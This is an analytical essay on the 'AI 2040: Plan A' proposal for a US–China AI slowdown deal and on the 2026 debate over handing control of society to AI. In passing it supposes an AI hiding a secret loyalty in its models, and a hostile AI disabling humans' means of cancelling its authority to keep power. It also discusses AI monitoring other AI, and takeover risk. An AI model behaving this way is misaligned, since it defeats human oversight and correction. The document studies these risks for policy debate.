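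The team has "complicated feelings" about Plan B. It might gain more time than Plan C, but it could start a war, and a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. The team has some sympathy for Plan S, but thinks an indefinite ban would be unstable and hard to win support for.

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. But he doubts it would work as written, because he thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes that trying it would turn up evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to a shutdown.

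### How the deal would work

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal and China accepts it. The Chinese government is worried about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and it is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Neither country trusts the other, so the deal relies on inspection.

The two governments would begin by controlling chips, because chips are hard to hide. A few companies design advanced chips and a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. The factories would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they did.

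The next job is to find the chips that already exist. Companies that have bought the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip), worth about $100 million, have to declare them. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. Analysts from many countries review the lists of purchases and sales. Satellite images later reveal some of the missing chips, and the two governments offer cash and amnesty to people who report the rest. Meanwhile, nobody may train a new model, though companies can keep running their old ones.

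The team expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Alexander. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario, each side is instead confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the world's supply, the untracked 1.5% is equivalent to 4.2 million H100s.

The known chips then go to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. The monitoring equipment for these sites doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks it could be ready in a year or two.

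Under the deal, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's computers are within easy reach of the other's army. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, but China would destroy them first. The United States would likewise destroy its own in Mongolia. Both countries would therefore lose much of the computing power they needed for a race. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

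From 2030, companies also have to publish nearly all their AI research. Kokotajlo told Axios that this means "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that anyone could see what a company's researchers see and run the same experiments. Governments and rival companies could then spot dangerous work and agree to ban it. A company would find it harder to hide a secret loyalty in its models, and dozens of other companies could catch up with the leaders. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, also liked this part of the plan.

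The drawback is that nobody can take back a published discovery, and somebody could use it on unmonitored computers. The team proposes steering progress towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms, because people can still switch off a data centre. This works only if regulators recognise a dangerous paper before it is widely read.

In the early 2030s the two countries set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise the limit together. They stop raising it in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Companies keep these systems in secure data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them. Vast numbers of these expert-level systems then spend years working on alignment, disease and most other problems.

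By then AI can do most office work, so the government shares out the fees that companies pay for computing power and robots. Alexander says this citizen's dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto, working from the scenario itself, gives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. The team has revised the document since July, which may explain the difference.

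Both versions depend on very fast growth. If the US economy, now about $32 trillion, grew by 50% in 2032, as in the scenario, and then doubled in each of the next three years, it would reach about $384 trillion. Paying $1 million to each of 270 million adults would take 70% of that. Paying $1.6 million each would exceed the economy's entire output, so Alexander's figure needs even faster growth. The team says it is unsure of its numbers and confident only that AI would transform the economy.

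Growth this fast could also start a new arms race. In Alexander's example, America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, and after ten years America is nine times bigger. That is right if the two economies start out the same size, because America's multiplies by 2.5 each year and China's by 2, and (2.5/2)¹⁰ is about 9.3. To prevent such a race, the countries in the deal restrict the fastest growth to special zones that all of them can monitor.

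In 2040, once experts are very confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy, but if one of them attempted a coup and ordered a launch, the AI could refuse. People go on to hand over so much that they could no longer shut it all down if they wanted to. (The wider dispute over such a handover comes in the next section.)

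### Why not go slower?

The team wants superintelligence as early as 2040, despite fears that it could kill everyone, mainly because international deals break down. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the last one lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. As an illustration, if Plan A's deal had an even chance of collapsing within ten years and the risk were the same every year, the chance of collapse would be 75% over 20 years and about 97% over 50.

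A longer deal would also give a secret project using the hidden chips more time to reach an intelligence explosion, which the team calculates would take more than ten years. Technology would improve in the meantime, and if a university's computers could one day train a dangerous system, inspectors could not find every computer capable of it. Alexander adds that AI could help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and people remain exposed to both while they wait.

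These are good reasons to have a deadline, but they don't point to 2040 in particular. Alexander thinks several of them would allow a few decades. He also says that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover only to keep the story moving, and that if the aligned AI systems asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them.

### Forecast or recommendation

The AI Futures Project paid a consultant, Richard Ngo, to criticise drafts of Plan A, and asked him to publish his remaining objections when it came out. He called the plan an optimistic forecast, because readers can't tell which events the team wants and which it included for realism.

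Ngo's main example is the handover. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039 and they hand over power in 2040. Ngo thinks ordinary people couldn't understand and agree to such a change that quickly. He can't tell whether the team likes this pace or thinks nothing slower is possible. He also objects to "five centuries in five years", the team's phrase for progress during the slowdown, because he doubts that anyone wants progress that fast. He worries that if even people known for their caution recommend this pace, anyone who wants a slower one will look unreasonable. He advised the team to remove every date after the deal.

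Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz writes that the authors would also like a slower handover, and that a story without dates would have drawn even more complaints. He is right about the story, but that doesn't explain why the title includes a date. Many people will never open the supplement and will learn only that a group worried about AI wants to hand power to it by 2040.

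### Planning around a race

Ngo objects to the deal itself because the team assumes that America and China will race unless someone prevents it. He thinks plans based on this assumption help to make it true, because they make racing look normal and restraint look naive. He compares the mistake to one by the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly favoured a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal. The logic seemed sound in the abstract, yet America and the Soviet Union managed to avoid a nuclear war.

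Ngo thinks the US and Chinese governments will be more afraid of what AI does at home than of a foreign rival. Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them, and Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires. China's leaders want above all to keep control of their own population. These concerns would give all of them reasons to be careful even without a foreign rival. Ngo would base any treaty on domestic rules, partly because leaders could use a deal imposed from above to increase their own power.

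Companies have used talk of a race to avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. But his testimony also shows that the idea of a race was established in Washington long before Plan A. Larsen defends the race framing by saying that people there already think this way, so a plan has to start from it. Mowshowitz also dislikes the framing but accepts that defence. He quotes a critic with the opposite complaint, that the team doesn't take American hostility to China seriously enough.

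Whether the talk does any harm depends on what the governments want. Suppose, using invented scores, that each country gets 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. A country that races alone gets 7, and one that slows down alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. A government that constantly hears that its rival is racing may put *p* below 4/7, and will then race even though both countries would prefer that both slow down. This is the case Ngo has in mind.

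Now suppose that racing alone scores 12. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, so changing how people talk won't help, and each country needs proof that the other has stopped. Plan A's inspections would help in both cases, since they raise *p* in the first and make it hard to race unnoticed in the second. So Ngo's argument is strong against the way the team describes the problem, but much weaker against the inspections. His objection to the description is part of the wider charge that plans can make a race look settled.

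The team has since moved a little towards him. In August it published some tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

### How fast the world could change

Ngo also thinks the team is too quick to assume a sudden leap in AI's power. He argues that anyone shown the test scores of today's AI in 2006 would have expected it to have transformed the world already. He suspects that clever systems, like clever people, may have trouble building on one another's work. Psychologists, for example, are intelligent and pass difficult exams, but in his view they have made little reliable progress in recent decades. He expects that in 10 to 20 years control of AI will matter about as much as control of the American or Chinese military does today, which would be a huge change but not a sudden jump to world domination.

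Kokotajlo answered that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, probably the most important one. Events since July have supported the arguments of both Kokotajlo and Ngo. Ngo had listed far-reaching scientific breakthroughs among the things AI had not achieved, and the Riemann proof came four months later. But in October, Imas still found the economy almost unchanged.

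George Hotz, whose company makes a hardware device about as complex as a phone, has a more practical objection. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he writes that it takes three months to make a chip and three weeks to ship parts from China by boat, and that more intelligence would not speed up either. He adds that suppliers send the wrong part and machines fail after 20 minutes. He also asks whether the team considered barnacles when it pictured a data centre in the ocean.

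Hotz is right about how long each step takes, but that doesn't determine how fast an economy can grow, because many factories can make chips at once. The growth rate depends more on how long the factories and robots take to build copies of themselves. Output can double every year if they need one year, but grows by about 15% a year if they need five.

Hardly anyone has worked out which is more likely. The research group Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It knew of only one public attempt to estimate this difficulty that made explicit assumptions about future AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system and found that, with plenty of robot labour, it could double in size in weeks. But a calculation like that can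 easily leave out practical problems such as wrong parts and barnacles.

Slower growth would do little harm to the agreement on chips, but it would make the dividend much harder to fund. In an economy of today's size, $25,000 for every adult would cost $6.75 trillion a year, or 21% of output. Mowshowitz thinks the plan could survive a much smaller boom. It might, but the team is counting on the boom to keep voters supporting the deal.

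Some critics don't expect superintelligence at all. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start, and wrote of an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him. Mowshowitz reasonably responds that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off should oppose Plan A and say so.

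### Would the two countries sign?

Friedman argues that shared fear is not enough for a bargain, because the two governments would still have to agree on who keeps the lead in technology, who sets the limit on capabilities, who inspects sites with military uses and who gets the wealth. He thinks the team avoids these questions by giving China much of what it would want.

That makes America the harder country to persuade, since it would be giving up its lead. A president who believed Lifland's table would sign at once to raise the chance of a great future from 10% to 42%, but one who thought America could win the race safely would see signing only as a loss of that lead.

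A commenter on an AI Futures Project post made the related point that China could sign, keep a secret project going and benefit even if the project failed, because America would have slowed down. The team had argued that such a project had less than a 10% chance of victory and so wasn't worth the risk. That is a good answer if China wants to win outright, but not if it only wants to catch up. Under Plan A, though, China would catch up legally by reading American research.

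Other doubts are about domestic politics. The software developer Kyle Corbitt couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, least of all after hearing that the Americans had chosen Canada as an easy target. A commenter on the launch announcement thought the team had overlooked the obvious alternative of the US government taking over the AI companies. The commenter argued that a government would have no reason to make a deal with China unless it believed in superintelligence, and if it did, it would not leave superintelligence to private companies.

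### If the deal fails

A failed deal could be worse than none, a problem Tom Davidson of Forethought calls dry tinder. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, and if the agreement collapsed they could use all of them at once to race. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway.

Some invented numbers show why, again with an even chance that the deal collapses. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 75% without a deal, and Plan A would cut it to 15% if the deal held but raise it to 85% if it collapsed. The overall risk under Plan A is then 50%, so the deal is well worth trying. But if the risk without a deal is only 10%, and Plan A would change it to 5% if the deal held or 30% if it collapsed, the overall risk is 17.5%, so the deal raises the risk.

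Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to solve this by destroying the computing power, provided both armies act as planned during a crisis. *Additional research for Plan A* also suggests a version that mainly limits computing power. This would leave less to fight over and might be easier to enforce, but it would also produce less of the growth that pays for the dividend.

*AI 2040: Plan A* says its own plan will probably not happen, so its supporters also need a fallback. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says they should work as hard as they can for a global pause while also preparing for Plan C, in which careful companies use whatever lead they have at the last moment. He thinks some safety advocates would now ruin Plan C to make a pause very slightly more likely.

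### A future that some people don't want

Other readers would object to the plan even if everything worked. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, by Rodriguez and Cox, reports that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario. (Hamamoto gives 17% for 2038, perhaps from a different version.) A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* called handing power to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses its writer's fear that the plan would destroy things he cared about.

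People outside America have their own reason to complain. Their dividend averages $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, when an American gets about 110 times as much. "Plan A" says this isn't fair and calls it "a concession to political reality".

Hotz considers the plan a world government that would take people's chips away. He wants everyone to own an AI that runs at home and never refuses an order. His own examples include an AI that helps its owner get away with murder, which is a good argument for some restrictions. His worry about power is more serious, because a government that can find 98.5% of the world's AI chips can also find out a lot about other things people do. To prevent abuse, the plan relies mostly on public research and the large number of companies and countries involved.

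Plan A's defenders reply that people should compare it with what would happen otherwise. Kokotajlo told Semafor that they are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth. Alexander sees the choice as one between a disaster in 2033 and a cure for cancer in 2035. That is a strong reply to people who share his forecast, but those who don't will compare Plan A with the life they have now.

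### Has anyone taken it up?

No government or political party appears to have adopted Plan A. The team published a one-page summary for policymakers in September, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader doubted that anything so strange would persuade working politicians. Another guessed that politicians' staff would read the plan and that it would make politicians more likely to ask the team for advice.

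An agreement with China became a subject of political debate in the autumn, though nothing suggests that Plan A was the cause. In mid-September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a chance for the two countries to cooperate on its most dangerous risks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China would never accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

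The SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth resembles the one in Plan A, but its sponsors can't offer China anything in return, and China would have no way to check that American companies were obeying.

Any serious agreement would need monitoring equipment that both countries trust. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations that are developing it, and they can finish the work without waiting for a president to endorse Plan A. If the equipment is ready by 2029, governments could also use it to verify compliance with a much smaller deal, such as a six-month pause in training.

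## Choosing what to plan for, and the 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence by about ten years, but people would still have to decide how to use that time. Most plans so far aim to prevent harms such as an AI takeover or mass poverty. If these plans succeeded, a huge range of futures would still be possible, including some in which everyone is safe and well fed but many people wish things had gone differently.

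*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that planners need something to aim for as well as outcomes to avoid: "You can't navigate by negation alone." People with very different values agree that extinction and mass suffering are bad, but they disagree about what a good life is, so that question gets much less attention.

In the series *Better Futures*, MacAskill makes the related argument that people could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still end up far short of what was possible. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and that the future would then be a quarter as good as it could be. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20. Removing all risk of disaster would raise that to 0.25. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain twelve times as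 large. It may also be far more than twelve times as hard, because engineers can work on making AI safe, but nobody knows how to make a civilisation four times better.

In July 2025 the computer scientist David Duvenaud and his colleagues held a workshop on what a stable and decent world after AGI might look like. Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative societies could survive against rivals that care only about copying themselves and gathering resources. Morgan MacInnes argued that competition over technology sometimes pushes states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model in which citizens can keep those protections under some conditions, such as when only two states are competing. Ngo, the critic of Plan A, suggested that relations between beings of very unequal power might be modeled on those between parents and children.

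Duvenaud hoped the event would make people realise that there was "basically no plan or positive vision out there", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. He also worried that it would instead suggest that "experts are calmly handling the situation", a mild form of the legitimation objection. Afterwards he said nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI.

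The heads of AI companies tend to talk about curing cancer and providing cheap energy. Hardly anyone objects to these goals, but achieving them wouldn't settle who governs or who gets the things that stay scarce however rich everyone becomes, such as the house with the best view.

### The case for leaving the destination open

Past ideas of paradise look flawed today. If the governments of 1900 had been able to make their values permanent, women in nearly every country would still be unable to vote, and the people responsible would have felt sure they were right. Anyone who commits society to a permanent goal now could be making a similar mistake.

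MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could still reach very good futures. People would first make themselves safe from catastrophe, avoid irreversible choices and keep the ability to change course. They could agree on these aims even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested a temporary ban on settling other star systems, which would leave decisions about ownership to people who knew more.

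Waiting makes sense only if people learn enough to justify the delay, during which some will die of diseases that a faster society would have cured. If one group can seize permanent control while everyone else is still thinking, someone also has to be able to stop it, and whoever can do that will be very powerful.

*Mapping Positive Visions* describes the same difficulty in a more liberal vision, in which communities live by their own values and anyone may leave. Someone must be able to enforce the right to leave, even against the strongest community, and nobody can leave that enforcer's jurisdiction. Today the enforcer is usually a state, but if some communities had superintelligent AI, it might need to be a superintelligence too. People trying to avoid imposing anyone's values could therefore end up giving an AI final authority over everyone.

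Most of these visions also leave out the period when people would have to bring them about. If shares of the new wealth depend on who owns what when it arrives, people have a strong reason to grab as much as they can beforehand, even though expecting everyone to be rich soon should give them less to fight over.

### Alexander and Ball in October 2026

Handover means humans deliberately giving AI systems final authority over some or all of society's direction. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, defended the idea in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover".

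He separates handover from successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even if that means overriding human interests. As Parekh summarises the distinction, supporters of handover still put human interests first but think that aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander finds this plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. The distinction is fair, because successionists do exist. The writer Ginevra Davis, for example, has called humanity a "bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

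Alexander describes five versions of handover, which he names Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else alone. "God" goes furthest. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

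Handing control to AI is easiest to accept for someone who thinks of government as a service. Few people want a say in how the water company removes bacteria, and if AI ran hospitals and courts better than officials do, insisting on officials would seem perverse. But governments also decide whose wishes prevail when people's wishes conflict. Whether to flood a valley for a reservoir or keep the village there has no correct answer for a cleverer administrator to find. The villagers may lose, but under an elected government they can campaign to replace the people who decided against them.

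"God" also depends on people being able to tell that the AI is fully aligned. If it is much smarter than the people testing it, their satisfaction may show only that it is persuasive. Somebody also has to say whose satisfaction counts, just as somebody has to say who "we" are in the claim that "we" will use superintelligence to solve our problems.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. He said the AI industry had largely accepted that machines would take increasing control of companies and governments. He called this the "silent consensus" and said people shared it because they thought it inevitable, not because they thought it good. "I despise the silent consensus," he added, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

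Ball cited the labour market as evidence against inevitability. Five or ten years ago, someone who held the consensus view and was told what AI could do in 2026 would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a good reason to distrust the timetable, but it doesn't rule out a slower loss of control. Ball accepted that he might be wrong. He thought that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people, society might have to abandon many of the basic principles of liberalism.

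In the lecture, Ball complained that the industry lacked "a positive vision for our institutional future" and urged people to use AI to expand their own abilities. A version of the lecture appeared on OpenAI's website on 18 November as Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that his views were not necessarily the company's. Expanding people's abilities is an attractive aim, but companies that can run without people may still not hire them.

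### Teslo's objection

The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo replied to this way of thinking in *Handing over humanity*, published on 11 November (Teslo, 2026). It begins with her conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed and that it was still much better than everybody dying.

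Teslo objects that even the happy version leaves people as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. She doesn't know whether any of this will happen, since the people who build a technology are often bad at predicting its effects, but she thinks outsiders have been too quick to dismiss the possibility.

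Self-determination and consent can exist without each other. If every adult on Earth voted to put an AI in charge forever, they would have consented, but their grandchildren would have no say. The reverse has also happened. American occupiers drafted most of Japan's postwar constitution in about a week in 1946, with little consent from the Japanese public. The Japanese have governed themselves under it ever since and have chosen not to amend it, though they could have.

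People arguing about handover often mix up very different arrangements. The table sorts some of these by how much AI would control, whether people could take back control, and who would have agreed to it.

| Example | What AI would control | Could people take it back? | Who would have agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | One task | Yes, by changing the law | Legislators and the people who buy the cars |
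| A veto over nuclear launches, as in Plan A | One power of government | With difficulty, since the AI is there to refuse orders | Governments |
| AI that decides who receives what income | Everyone's livelihood | Perhaps, while people still run the courts and police | Unclear |
| Alexander's "God" | The direction of civilisation | Only if the AI let them | Whoever was satisfied that it was aligned |
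| Gradual drift | A little more each year | Less easily each year | Nobody, because nobody asks |

Whether people can take control back matters more than how much they give away. A truly benevolent AI would presumably return its authority if people wanted it back, so they gain little by making the handover permanent. If the AI turned out to be less benevolent than they thought, they would badly need to be able to reverse it.

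The best argument for making a handover permanent is that bad people could also use any means of reversing it. For example, a president who wanted to give illegal orders could switch off the AI that refuses them. A treaty could reduce this danger by allowing cancellation only if large majorities in many national parliaments vote for it, since a would-be dictator can intimidate one parliament much more easily than 50.

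Some invented scores show how sure people would have to be. A permanent handover scores 100 if the AI is as good as they hope and 0 if it isn't. A handover that people can cancel scores 95 in the good case, because they sometimes interfere when they shouldn't, and 40 in the bad case, because they sometimes get out in time. If *p* is the chance that the AI is good, the permanent version is better when

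100*p* > 95*p* + 40(1 − *p*)

which means *p* has to be above 89%.

However, an AI determined to keep power would probably disable the means of cancelling before anyone used it. If the bad case scores 5 instead of 40 for this reason, the permanent version scores higher whenever *p* is above 50%, although nobody should hand over control at those odds. The right to cancel helps a lot if the AI has slightly misunderstood what people want, but very little if it is hostile. The only good protection against a hostile AI is not to put it in charge.

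### Amodei's denial

The dispute reached the heads of the AI companies on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer, and that it would likewise be irrational or even unethical to refuse AI's help once it is demonstrably better at preventing disasters. Mills also reported that an Anthropic slide from several years ago, which emerged in a lawsuit, described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

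Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He argued that an autocrat might also make decisions faster than a parliament, but that this is no reason to have an autocrat.

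He accused the article of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. He favours a great deal of the second kind, but would slow or stop it where it threatened severe job losses, or where AI was building the next generation of AI without enough human supervision.

Some of the earlier remarks that Mills collected fit this distinction well. In February Amodei said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which sounds like driving and medicine. He has also said people will often want to keep control even where AI would decide better. In 2024 he predicted AI systems would lead scientific projects and order humans around, which involves more authority than carrying out a task but much less than governing.

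The income example in the table is harder to fit. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei described, as one possibility among others, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. He said that these judgements could derive from human values. Even so, deciding what everyone on Earth receives is governing by any ordinary definition. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), his reply did not address his previous remarks on the subject. A sentence withdrawing or explaining the income remark would have helped.

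Commentators disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the denial matches everything Amodei has said in public. He traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh notes that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke in a 2025 interview of expecting a "handoff". Amodei himself once said that the closest picture of a good future was in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent machines called Minds run a civilisation of contented humans.

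Liking a novel doesn't commit Amodei to a policy, and he doesn't seem to have called publicly for a handover that people couldn't reverse. But his distinction between tasks and government gives less protection than he suggests, because governing consists largely of tasks. If AI drafts the laws, assesses the taxes, forecasts the effects and advises the voters, ministers may have little left to do beyond giving formal approval.

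His rivals have their own reasons to reject a handover in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman called a gradual handover "terrible". According to Mills, some AI leaders privately fear that talk of giving decisions to AI will feed the public backlash, which would give them an incentive to reject it whatever they believed. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they use phrases such as "human control and agency" without much changing what they build. That is a fair criticism of Altman's phrases, though OpenAI went further five days later by calling for limits on superintelligence.

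### What researchers and the public think

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the handover view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. Her estimate is an impression from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, not a survey result. It is also unclear how many of them want a handover. Williams describes them as supporters, but the man at the start of Teslo's essay was resigned to rule by AI and hoped only that it would be better than extinction. Ball told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and that "People don't always think it's good."

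The evidence about the American public is much better. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as success. Teslo (2026) published the results in *Building an unpopular world* on 28 November. The poll found that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% had a negative view of an AI-run future, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Only 20% welcomed a world without work. Teslo compares this with the 23% of Americans who told another pollster that they wanted the United States to take over Greenland.

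With 2,000 people, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way, or somewhat more after weighting, so chance can't explain these majorities, though the wording might explain part of them. Being "run by" a superintelligence sounds much like Alexander's "God", and someone could reject that and still want an AI that can refuse to launch nuclear weapons. The 68% who want humans to make all major decisions seem to reject more than rule by a superintelligence, although they each had to decide which decisions count as major.

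Some people who want AI to stop advancing do not want it to stop permanently. In the same poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. So at least 13% of the sample would push the button without ruling out such agents altogether.

Other polls had similar results. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that across five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll asked a different question, which helps explain the 22-point gap, but none found a majority with the opposite view.

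People who have never experienced superintelligence might change their minds about it after a few years of excellent free medical care, or they might come to dislike it more. Teslo concludes only that, in either case, many people in the industry put the risk of extinction at 10% or higher and are taking that risk for a future that most Americans say they don't want.

### Is there another plan?

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, also rejected the silent consensus in November. Boaz Barak of OpenAI went further and sketched how people might stay in charge. They would use AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems more capable than misaligned ones. The aligned systems could then keep the others too weak to endanger the world. Barak doesn't think this will succeed on the present path. It would require limiting how fast AI improves, and he has no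 good way to do that.

Mowshowitz praised Barak's post and took it as proof that "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover and have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps an AI, will work out the details. In his view, every alternative he has seen is either worse than handover or would soon fall apart, except not building superintelligence.

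Competition is the main reason to expect human control to fail. Imagine a company whose AI systems make a million important decisions a day, when one person can properly check only 50. Checking them all would take 20,000 people. A rival that checks one in a hundred needs only 200, so it will have lower costs and respond faster. Governments could require every company to check more, but each country would then be tempted to require less than its rivals. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon similarly observed that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal.

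People can be in charge without checking every decision, though. Shareholders never see most of what a company does, but they appoint directors, read audited accounts and can dismiss the directors if the results are bad. Voters do something similar with governments. The equivalent for AI would be a handover that people can cancel, which would need reliable monitoring of the kind Barak describes. He does have a plan, although it is badly unfinished.

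The instability that troubles Mowshowitz also affects his own plan, because a country that kept building superintelligence while the others abstained would gain an enormous advantage. However, inspectors can check that a country isn't building it, as they would under Plan A, while it is much harder to find out whether a minister understood the recommendation she signed.

That problem could produce a handover that nobody chose. If a minister accepts 499 of 500 recommendations because she can't find anything wrong with them, she has still formally made all 500 decisions. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari's biggest fear is that within 5, 10 or 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Elections would continue, but the winners would be in charge of systems they couldn't understand.

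Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their own research and development they have automated. That would be a sensible place to start, because the companies are likely to hand their own work over to AI before any government hands over a ministry. The requirement would not slow anything down, and without it a government might not learn that people had stopped directing AI research until some time afterwards.

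### Who would have to agree

Amodei says AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and those processes might begin with deciding whether to build it. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that no public has voted for a technology designed to replace its labour and that none would. Anthropic once invited around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it trains its model on. Lovely objects that exercises like this ask people how they would adjust AI without asking whether they want it.

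Unlike the builders of power stations, AI developers think they are risking human extinction, though voters rarely get to decide on any technology before it exists. Amodei also faces a timing problem. In September he told CBS that some combination of elected governments might share in overseeing AI, and that arranging it would be "the work of years", but he expects AI that could threaten national security much sooner than that.

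A vote on whether to let AI run the economy would be a much better test of what people want if it were held while most of them still have jobs. If AI already did most of the work and funded everyone's income, a "no" might cost people that income, so a "yes" would be weak evidence of what they wanted.

Lovely suggests a citizens' assembly, or a referendum on the scale of Brexit, to decide whether companies may let AI improve itself. Brexit shows why the wording of the question would matter. Voters in 2016 chose to leave the European Union without choosing what would replace membership, and Parliament argued about it for more than three years. A ballot on "handover" would be even vaguer unless it specified which powers AI would receive and how people could take them back. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, so even a clear result in a US vote would leave out nearly everyone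 a superintelligence would affect.

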